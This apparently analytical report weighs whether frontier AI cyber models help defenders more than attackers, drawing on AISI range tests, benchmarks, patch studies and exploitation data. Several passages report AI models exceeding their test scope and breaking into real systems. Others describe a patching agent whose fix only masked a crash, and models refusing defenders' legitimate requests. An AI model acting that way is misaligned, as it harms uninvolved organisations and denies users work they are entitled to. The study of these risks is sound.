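AISI also tracks each model's "cyber time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. In February, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, but AISI could not tell by how much because they completed nearly all of its tasks. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview succeeded at all six on every attempt.

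### A network with no planted way in

AISI partly answered the question it left open in April with Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the builders did not leave a route for the attacker to find.

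*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with three separate parts (corporate, management and research), each with its own Windows accounts and administrators. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches each machine for malicious activity, and a special workstation for administrators. The model started without a login, on a machine that could reach the network. Its goal was to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which an attacker can often use in place of the password.

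OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its median time was 15.4 hours, much longer than the five hours in that headline, and its median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. To get in, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen similar behavior in its earlier ranges.

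Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company. No security team was watching for intrusions or responding to them. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network and skip the planned first stage, breaking into an outward-facing machine. The lack of defenders matters more than the router mistake, because real networks have misconfigured routers too, and a 15-hour run would give a security team plenty of time to notice something.

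Other tests had similar results. The security firm Irregular tests models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had finished by June. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. These findings independently support Greg Brockman's premise that open-weight models trail by only a few months, at least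 in attack.

Google's models are largely missing from these comparisons. AISI's April chart of results on The Last Ones covers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in December the institute said only that it expected to test other developers' models on Zero Energy.

### Attack skill and defensive skill

AISI's results confirm that models from more than one company have the capability the developers warned about. The results support the claim that these models are dangerous more directly than the claim that they help defenders, but Anthropic has cited them for both. Its May report on Project Glasswing listed four pieces of evidence from outside testers and partners. One was Mozilla's repair of Firefox. The other three measured the models' ability to attack: AISI's ranges, a test of web exploits by the security company XBOW, and two academic benchmarks of exploit writing, ExploitBench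 and ExploitGym.

Attack skill has some value to defenders. Companies pay people to break into their networks so that they can fix the weaknesses, and a model that can finish The Last Ones could presumably do some of that work. But most defensive work is different, such as reading logs, deciding which alarms to take seriously, and repairing software without breaking it, and a good attacker may be poor at these tasks.

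In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested the same models at both attack and defence. For attack they used Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. For defence they used an exercise by the software company Splunk, in which the model searches a fictional company's security records to work out how intruders defaced its website and infected it with ransomware. The exercise has 31 scored questions, and a model loses points for each hint it needs. Each run could cost up to $2.10.

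| Model | Attack challenges solved | Attack runs refused | Investigation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 of 117 | 88.4% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest at attacking, but Claude Opus 4.8 beat it by 13 points at investigating. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had low attack scores because their safeguards led them to refuse nearly every attack task. Both still did well at investigating, which suggests that a developer can block much offensive use without losing this kind of defensive use.

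Spending more also improved attack results more than defence results. Raising DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget from $0.80 to $2.10 per attack challenge increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling its budget for the defensive investigation from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by less than one point. These results cover only one model on two tests, but they give some reason to doubt that extra computing power helps both sides equally.

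The investigation scores are probably too high. Splunk published the exercise years ago, and Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the records. They also gave the models earlier findings for 23 of the 31 questions, whereas a real investigator would start with none.

### Patches that stop one crash

Developers say that their models both find and fix flaws, and the claim about fixing is easier to test. The usual method is to rerun the original demonstration of the flaw and see whether the program still crashes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can be misleading.

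One example comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passes many values to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in one check, it sometimes didn't, and another part of mruby then treated an ordinary value as a list and went outside the proper area of memory. The human developers corrected the check in the compiler, while the AI agent added a test where the crash had occurred. The agent's test stopped the reported crash, but a similar command could still cause one, and some harmless programs could now get the wrong values without warning.

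Researchers at the University of Maryland built 213 patching tasks from flaws in 32 real projects. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the nearby code so that a model could not just repeat a fix it had seen in training. This was a concern because a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the developers' own. The researchers tested 11 agents, including the top three from the AI Cyber Challenge, a patching competition.

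The top three agents passed more than 97% of tasks on the usual check. Their scores fell to 75–82% when the researchers tried other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and to about half when the patched program also had to behave correctly on ordinary inputs. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and larger budgets did not help.

PatchBench is deliberately hard. It includes only flaws whose cause lies somewhere other than where the program crashes, so agents would presumably do better on a typical mix. But such flaws made up at least 92 of the 300 tasks in the older benchmark. The PatchBench result is relevant to any claim about fixes that relies on an automatic check, though less so to Google DeepMind's 72 CodeMender patches if maintainers reviewed them before accepting them. Nobody outside the companies seems to have retested the thousands of repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic attribute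 to their scanning tools.

### Detection and response

Evidence on detection is less reliable. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had false-positive rates of 10% to 50% when judging whether individual functions were flawed. AISLE likewise found that cheap models often flagged corrected code. On five test websites with 118 known flaws, the six models found only 4% to 8% of the flaws, or 10% to 19% with standard security tools. The researchers work for a company and argue for specialised security models, which did much better in their test, so someone without that interest should repeat the test.

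Response, which means stopping an attack in progress, has had the least testing. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) reports 18 trials in which AI agents defended a small simulated company against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. The agents blocked the right connections and contained the attack in 13 trials. In four others the software rejected the agent's report because it was in the wrong format, and in one the agent decided to do nothing. Every trial contained an attack, so the figures do not show how often the agents would cut off legitimate users by mistake. That risk is a major reason companies hesitate to let software act by itself.

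Safeguards can also hinder defenders. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff asked leading models for help with critical defensive work. The models refused, and Hugging Face switched to open-weight ones. *CyberDualEval* tests models on 430 tasks, which involve analysing a known flaw, demonstrating it or writing an exploit for it, and concludes that leading models are inconsistent in the defensive help they give. This makes the high scores in Splunk's exercise look less reassuring, because a model that answers questions about old records may still refuse to help a defender handle live attack code.

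Neither AISI nor METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, seems to have published a test of defensive security work. None of the tests described here measures defensive uplift, because none compares human defenders who have a model with those who don't. AISI could get closer to the net effect by putting a model on the defending side of a range like Zero Energy and measuring how often the attacker still wins. In April AISI said it planned to build ranges with real-time incident response, which Zero Energy does not yet have.

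### How independent are the evaluators?

No developer seems to have commissioned PatchBench or the study by Kassianik and colleagues, who used models that any customer could pay for. That gave them freedom but limited what they could measure. They point out that their 0% score for Claude Fable 5's attack skills measures its safeguards. An evaluator needs the developer to turn off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who had got round them.

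AISI had that kind of access for Zero Energy, as did Irregular for its earlier test, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, in which the model solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. AISI is part of the British government and doesn't rely on AI companies for its budget, but it needs them to provide models. It could report on the newer Mythos Preview, which scored twice as high as the earlier model on The Last Ones, only because Anthropic provided it. An evaluator that receives only an early checkpoint may therefore publish figures that are too low by the time customers have the model.

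Developers also pay for some of the work. Anthropic hired the six firms that check its findings and supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which its own model then came first. That support is a reason to give the two benchmarks less weight than AISI's ranges. It doesn't mean that they favour Anthropic, though, and other researchers can run them on other models.

Short testing periods are a problem because the tests have become long. A typical run by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy took almost two days. An evaluator with a week or two before a release can fit in only a few runs like that unless it can do many at once, and cutting them short makes the model look weaker than it is. AISI's two posts on Mythos Preview don't mention how long AISI had the model. They also don't mention what AISI and Anthropic agreed about publication, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic could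 have delayed or removed anything.

Some secrecy is unavoidable. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover and exploit serious zero-days in several real systems, and there is good reason to withhold the details until those flaws can be fixed. Giving evaluators access is also risky, because anyone who stole an evaluator's login could use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in May that even with safeguards, no company could yet reliably prevent the misuse of a model like Mythos Preview.

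The tests can also cause harm. During AISI tests with live internet access this summer, models went beyond their assigned scope, and some runs affected real people and organisations, according to OpenAI and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

This is a good argument for tighter controls on testing, but not for keeping outsiders away, because developers' own controls have failed too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which a misconfigured test had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic found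 three in its first search of its records. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the search had missed and that staff were compiling for METR to review.

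## Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Nobody seems to have published a measured net effect for any of the models that developers offer to defenders. Most published figures cover only one side. Companies report how many flaws their models have found or helped to fix, but don't subtract any benefit to attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the harm that AI adds to cyberattacks and sets the benefit to defenders at zero, so its estimate is an upper limit. It calls a matching model of the defenders' side "necessary work, not an optional extension".

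The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by independent experts, left open in February whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. One difficulty is that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect more attacks or better detection. Another is that methods are scarce. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little research on how to estimate the risks of frontier AI, and some of the work that mentions measures barely explains where they come from.

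### How more findings can go with more break-ins

An example with invented numbers shows why the number of flaws defenders find is a poor measure of the net effect. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 serious undiscovered flaws. With their present tools, attackers would find 20 of them in the next year and use each to break into ten organisations, which makes 200 break-ins. A developer then gives a new model to defenders, who use it to find 600 of the flaws. Maintainers are busy and users update slowly, so only 100 fixes reach users' machines in time.

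Those 100 fixes cover a tenth of all the flaws, so attackers can no longer use about two of their 20, and break-ins fall to 180. If attackers get the model as well, they find 30 flaws instead of 20. The table gives the number of break-ins in each case.

| Fixes installed in time | Attackers keep their old tools | Attackers also get the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 |
| 100 | 180 | 270 |
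| 500 | 100 | 150 |

With 100 fixes, defenders' use of the model prevents 20 break-ins (200 − 180) and attackers' use adds 100 (300 − 200). The simple formula therefore gives a net increase of 80 break-ins. The true increase is 70, because the formula ignores that defenders have already fixed one of the ten extra flaws that attackers find. With 500 fixes, and the same 600 flaws found by defenders, there are 50 fewer break-ins than if nobody had the model.

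The answer also depends on how attackers came to have the model. If they would have obtained a similar one anyway, the comparison should start from 300 break-ins, and even the slow programme prevents 30. This is essentially the argument Anthropic and OpenAI make for a head start. Someone who thinks the developer's work gave attackers the tool would start from 200 and conclude that the slow programme left everyone worse off. AISI's results for open-weight models make it likely that attackers will get such tools, but don't show who is responsible.

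### The case for defenders

Despite his complaint about Glasswing's few fixes, Bruce Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, on his blog, argues that a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and deny it to attackers forever, while an attacker's discovery is useful only until somebody fixes the flaw. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, an essay from May on the same blog, gives the example of the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox, which attackers will never be able to use again. Schneier also expects AI to become a normal part of software development, finding and fixing flaws as programmers work.

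Early access and access to source code both strengthen this argument, though source code may strengthen it less than it used to. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security that AI models were also finding flaws in commercial products whose code may not be public.

Chauvin explains in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* why the advantage might shift from attackers to defenders as searching for flaws gets cheaper. Attackers can use only the flaws they have found and defenders have not. While both sides search only a small part of the world's software, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. Once both sides search almost all of it, defenders will also have found most of the flaws that attackers find.

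A simple calculation suggests that if both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers could gain at first and lose that gain only later. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds the same share of them. If each finds 1%, attackers have ten flaws, and defenders will probably have found none of those ten. If each finds half, attackers have 500, of which defenders have found 250, leaving 250 usable. The number of usable flaws falls back to about ten only when each side finds 99%. The real increase may be smaller, because the two sides' searches are probably not independent. Garrity said that people using AI models keep finding the same bugs, and such overlap helps defenders. But the calculation also assumes that a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it, even if users have not yet installed the patch. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* expects a difficult 2026 and 2027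 because patches reach users slowly.

A little experimental evidence favors defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents, in which the defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities and the attackers gained a first foothold in 28.3% of cases. But when defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* describes this as an equilibrium, but with only 23 contests, a real advantage for either side could easily have gone undetected.

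### The case for attackers

Schneier himself thinks that finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing one, and he expects the near future to be more dangerous. The best data on slow fixing come from a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, a US telecoms company. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations have most reason to fix the flaws that attackers are known to use, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists, but they had completely fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier.

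Exploiting vulnerabilities also overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's study. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data run from November 2024 to October 2025, so Glasswing cannot be responsible. Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Defenders were therefore falling behind before the new models added to their work. CyberScoop (2026) reported that Microsoft's monthly update for July 2026 fixed 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206, set a month before.

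Attackers act much faster than defenders patch. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports the security company Rapid7's finding that in the third quarter of 2026 attackers exploited serious flaws within three days on average. Pogorelec (2026) also covers Rapid7's research, in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. These figures describe only the flaws that attackers chose to exploit, and attackers leave most flaws alone. But a median patching time of six weeks is far too long for the flaws they do exploit.

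*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why delay does so much harm. It models unpatched flaws as a queue, and the attackers interested in each flaw as a branching process, in which each attacker gives rise to a random number of others. If that number averages more than one, the group tends to grow exponentially until the patch arrives. If the group doubled every week, a rate invented here for illustration, one attacker would become about 24 after 32 days and about 71 after 43 days, so Verizon's 11 extra days would triple the number. The model also implies that faster patching is not enough if defenders are still slow to discover flaws.

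In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan expect defenders to do well with phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to test and update. They are more worried about cars, fridges, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems, which are connected to networks but seldom get updates, and some of which can't be patched at all. A model that finds flaws in these systems helps attackers but leaves owners with few fixes to install. They recommend putting such equipment behind strict, constantly updated firewalls and warn that there may be "a few years of constant hacks" before things settle down.

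*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that attackers also need only one gap, while defenders have to protect every route. A company that fixes 45 of its 50 serious flaws still leaves an intruder five to choose from. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an intruder who gets in still has to move through the network without being noticed, and every step gives the defenders another chance to stop him.

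Using AI is also easier for attackers than for defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin. One reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, is that there are no standard quality checks for AI tools, so organisations that depend on reliability hesitate to adopt them. A criminal whose tool fails can try another target. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on critical infrastructure, reaches a similar conclusion. Organisations with little money and old systems are the worst placed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that they face stronger attackers but cannot adopt AI defences, and that a country cut off from the best models could be in the same position.

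Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, said in August that AI had already shifted the balance towards attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Palo Alto Networks sells security products and is a Glasswing partner, so it benefits if customers are worried, but real cases give the claim some support. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack system that exploits already patched flaws without human input, which makes slow updating more dangerous. AI agents have also used a zero-day in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, to gain full control of a machine, and CISA listed the flaw in November (The Hacker News, 2026, *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day*).

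Nobody knows how common such attacks are. Townsend reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. That is probably an undercount, because an exploit written with a model's help can look just like one written without it.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on what defenders do next. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can transform defence but will not do so automatically. It warns that attackers may move faster during the transition, and notes that the best defensive results so far have come from pilots and controlled settings.

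### Exploitation in 2026

If attackers were gaining more than defenders, they would probably be exploiting many more flaws. Garrity (2026) looked for such a rise and reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that VulnCheck learned of 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the same period.

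| VulnCheck's measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of new CVEs | 2.7% (second half of 2023) | 1.4% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025) | about 200 |
| Share of exploited flaws used on or before the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

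The first three rows are reassuring, but the last is not. Garrity suspects that attackers have become faster, but said on the podcast that better detection could also explain the shorter time. His median is much longer than Rapid7's three days, probably because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers started exploiting only this year.

He also checked the 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. They had exploited one of the 126 CVEs that he could trace to Anthropic's findings at the time. He concluded that for now, giving defenders advanced models probably helps them more than it helps attackers, and that the danger has been overhyped. His data don't establish the first conclusion, because they show that attacks have not grown in line with disclosures but don't show the reason.

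Other sources mostly agree about the trend. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new CVEs of high or critical severity in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number newly exploited stayed at about 40. In September Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

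"Steady" may also mean steady at a high level. Rapid7 (2026) found that attackers exploited 146 serious new flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The 2025 total averages about 37 a quarter, close to the 40 in the second quarter of 2026. If the two counts use the same definition, exploitation roughly doubled the year before Glasswing and then stayed near that level.

### Companies with access and companies without it

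National totals can't show what Glasswing contributed. The best attempt to isolate its effect comes from Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 large American organisations that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. He looked at the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and estimated this equation:

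**log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access**

N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect accounts for some firms always having more than others, and the month effect removes changes that affect all firms. β measures how much more disclosures grew at firms with access than at firms without it. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 120%, or some 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month. Disclosures of vulnerabilities with a high potential impact rose about two and a half times. The number of vulnerabilities that firms were known to have found themselves rose from about four per firm each month to 32.

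The extra work did not visibly slow repairs. Mosk examined flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' discoveries to vendors, and found that the Glasswing firms fixed them about as quickly as before. But this comparison covers only flaws that vendors eventually fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners had found many more that were still secret, and repairs to those may have been delayed.

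The estimated increase falls from 120% to about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead of Chinese ones, and the statistical evidence is weaker. That comparison stops in May, before the biggest rise in disclosures, which could explain part of the difference. But Chinese firms could not use OpenAI's models either, and those models improved during the same months, so some of the 120% may come from American AI in general and not from Mythos Preview. Mosk adjusts for Anthropic's earlier public models, but that adjustment cannot remove the effect of OpenAI's releases after April.

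Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional vulnerabilities. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Mosk explains that this is mostly because the Glasswing firms disclosed more vulnerabilities. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those (1.7%) within three months. Doubling the disclosures would halve that share without preventing any attacks. The number exploited did not change, though with so few cases he could rule out only a large change, such as a doubling.

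If defenders are finding flaws before attackers can use them, the number of zero-days used in attacks should eventually fall, but it has not fallen yet. Mosk thinks it may be too early to see a drop, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

He also found two side effects that any estimate of the net effect should include. Outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported fewer flaws there and more in other companies' products, so firms without the model may have benefited too. But the number of Glasswing vulnerabilities with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures, so users who update late now face more ready-made attacks.

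### Why low exploitation doesn't settle the question

A flat number of exploited flaws is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or even some harm, because nobody knows what the number would have been otherwise. VulnCheck's count rose from about 450 to 495. Suppose that attackers' own AI tools would have pushed it to 600 if defenders had not had the new models. Then those models kept attackers from using 105 flaws. If it would have stayed at 450, the models prevented nothing and may have helped attackers. (The 600 is invented, and no data show which case is closer to the truth.)

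Attackers may also be leaving the new flaws alone for reasons unrelated to defence. Garrity suggested on the podcast that there are a limited number of criminals, who keep attacking the products they know and like. They don't need another thousand flaws. If AI agents start doing the work for them, the number of criminals could stop limiting the number of attacks, and flaws that look harmless today would become useful. Low exploitation now would then mean only that the harm had not happened yet.

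Some exploitation also goes undetected for months. For exploited flaws in the Glasswing firms' products, the median first evidence of an attack appears on the day the flaw is published. For those in the Chinese firms' products, many of which are routers and cameras, Mosk found that it appears 175 days after publication. Evidence may therefore still emerge that attackers were already exploiting flaws published in the summer of 2026.

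Counting flaws also doesn't measure how many victims each one had. A flaw that a government uses against a single target adds one to VulnCheck's total, as does a flaw that a criminal network uses against hundreds of thousands of machines. Counting break-ins would be a better test. If a developer expanding a programme like Glasswing had more suitable applicants than places, it could admit them in random order and compare break-ins at the organisations admitted early with break-ins at those still waiting. The comparison would need hundreds of organisations and honest reporting of attacks, but it would not require finding a similar group of firms in another country.

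### A duty to weigh benefits, without a method

The industry has accepted in principle that somebody should do this weighing. The Frontier Model Forum is an association whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, states that firms deciding whether a model is too risky "must also weigh and consider defender benefits".

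The report gives no method for weighing risks against benefits. It leaves that to future work and says the final decision needs input from security experts, policymakers and others outside the companies. Nearly everything it describes measures attack. The companies' thresholds cover, for example, whether a model can find zero-days or carry out an attack by itself. Only Meta's mentions defenders directly, and it covers whether a model can find and exploit critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them".

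Yet a controlled trial, one of the testing methods it lists, could measure part of the benefit. Developers could give a new model to half of a group of security analysts and existing tools to the rest, ask everyone to investigate the same break-in or repair the same program, and compare the results. They could then run a similar trial with people playing the attackers. The two trials would measure how much the model helps each side compared with existing tools, but they could not predict how many real attackers would use it or how quickly patches would spread.

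### When the developer's own model breaks in

The net-effect formula leaves out harm that nobody intended. In the summer of 2026, developers' own models broke into systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere. These break-ins are neither defenders' use nor attackers' use, but the victims still have to investigate and repair the damage.

Critics have mostly treated the break-ins as failures of control. Johnson (2026) interviewed security experts about them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the break-ins seriously but objected to people using them as evidence of a coming catastrophe. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, said companies could restrict what agents are allowed to do and watch for unusual behaviour. Neither weighed the incidents against the benefits that developers claim. OpenAI comes closer to doing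 so in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its October post on helping defenders, where it says that AI systems acting beyond their intended boundaries create new risks.

If a developer uses defensive benefits to justify building and testing ever more capable models, accidents during testing are among the harms to weigh against those benefits. For a hospital deciding whether to scan its software with a finished model, the relevant risk is that the model will cause an accident there. In most of the summer's cases, according to Martin, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Better containment could therefore reduce the harm from such accidents without making the models less useful to defenders.

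### Why biology is different

Developers also say that their models can help biodefence, which includes detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. The trackers and cyber ranges that outsiders use to judge security models can't test these claims. The *International AI Safety Report* says that some products for biological research and cybersecurity go only to vetted organisations, but this describes only who gets access. An outside assessment of the benefit would have to show that researchers with a model produced a working test, drug or vaccine sooner than they would have with existing tools.

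Protection against a new pathogen would take much longer to reach people than a software patch does. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but US regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. A model that designed it in an hour would have saved two days out of eleven months. Most of the rest went on trials and manufacturing. Health workers then had to inject each dose, whereas a software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight. A head start of a few months might be enough to repair a browser, but it would achieve much less against a new pathogen unless the vaccine or treatment was already close to ready.

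## Who gets access, and does commercial interest taint the claims?

Early access mainly helps the organisations that get it, and Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview largely to companies that already had strong security teams, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. In the week of the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts and open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release the model publicly so that every defender could use it to look for flaws. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, was struck by how much everyone depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

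### Hospitals, factories and regional banks

Bruce Schneier and David Lie developed this criticism on Schneier on Security, in the April essay where they also asked for the model's false-alarm rate. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which for software means popular open-source projects, the big browsers and the Linux kernel. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to start with the companies that make this software, because they could patch it before attackers caught up. But industrial control systems, medical device software and regional banks' custom systems look much less like the training data, so Mythos Preview is probably worst at finding flaws there. An attacker who knows such a system well can supply the knowledge the model lacks, and may find flaws before Anthropic's engineers, who don't have that knowledge. Schneier and Lie argued that fifty companies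 could not replace the expertise of a whole research community, so they wanted Anthropic to give access to academics and specialists, such as control-system engineers and people who secure medical devices.

Later tests cast some doubt on the idea that the models are weak outside familiar software. A newer version of Mythos Preview did finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated network with industrial control systems, but one such network is limited evidence about thousands of real products. A reader who commented on the essay asked whether anybody needs a model as good as Mythos to find flaws in industrial, medical and regional banking software, which in his experience is usually very insecure. If he is right, a maker of hospital equipment could start with a cheap model and wouldn't need Anthropic's permission. AISLE's results with cheap models lend this some support, but AISLE tried them on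 operating systems, not medical devices.

Schneier and Lie also objected that Anthropic, a private company with limited staff and money, was deciding alone which infrastructure got protection first. This objection applies regardless of how well the model works. If Anthropic missed a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision. Schneier and Lie thought that no company should have this power, however good its intentions. They did not accuse Anthropic of acting badly, and they took its decision to hold the model back as evidence that it was serious.

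By June the US government also had a say in who could use Anthropic's models. President Trump issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline days after releasing them, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Later that month OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at Trump's request. These restrictions were a form of public control, but they were far from the internationally coordinated oversight that Schneier and Lie had in mind, and they kept the models from defenders as well as attackers.

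Their essay proposed independent audits under rules coordinated between countries, a duty to publish aggregate performance figures, and funded access for researchers at universities and civil-society groups. Another reader objected that the essay did not mention the risks of wider access, and asked how much worse those would get once professors shared the model with their graduate students. The risk grows quickly with the number of organisations. If each had a 1% chance of leaking its access in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Access may have leaked even from the small group. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026* mentions a report that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos, although a wiki is a weak source.

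This objection applies mainly to funded access. A false-alarm rate is of no use to an attacker, and auditors could work on the developer's premises. Schneier and Lie also wrote that they wanted developers to share as much data as possible in the short term, and that they were not necessarily asking for models like Mythos to become widely available.

A better reply to the charge of unfairness is that fixing shared software protects people who never had the model. A clinic that uses Firefox received Mozilla's 271 fixes in an ordinary free update, without needing access to Mythos Preview. This reply is weaker for the systems that worried Schneier and Lie. The clinic's infusion pump may run software that nobody outside the manufacturer has examined. A fix to any shared library in the pump helps only once the manufacturer builds it into a new version and the clinic installs it.

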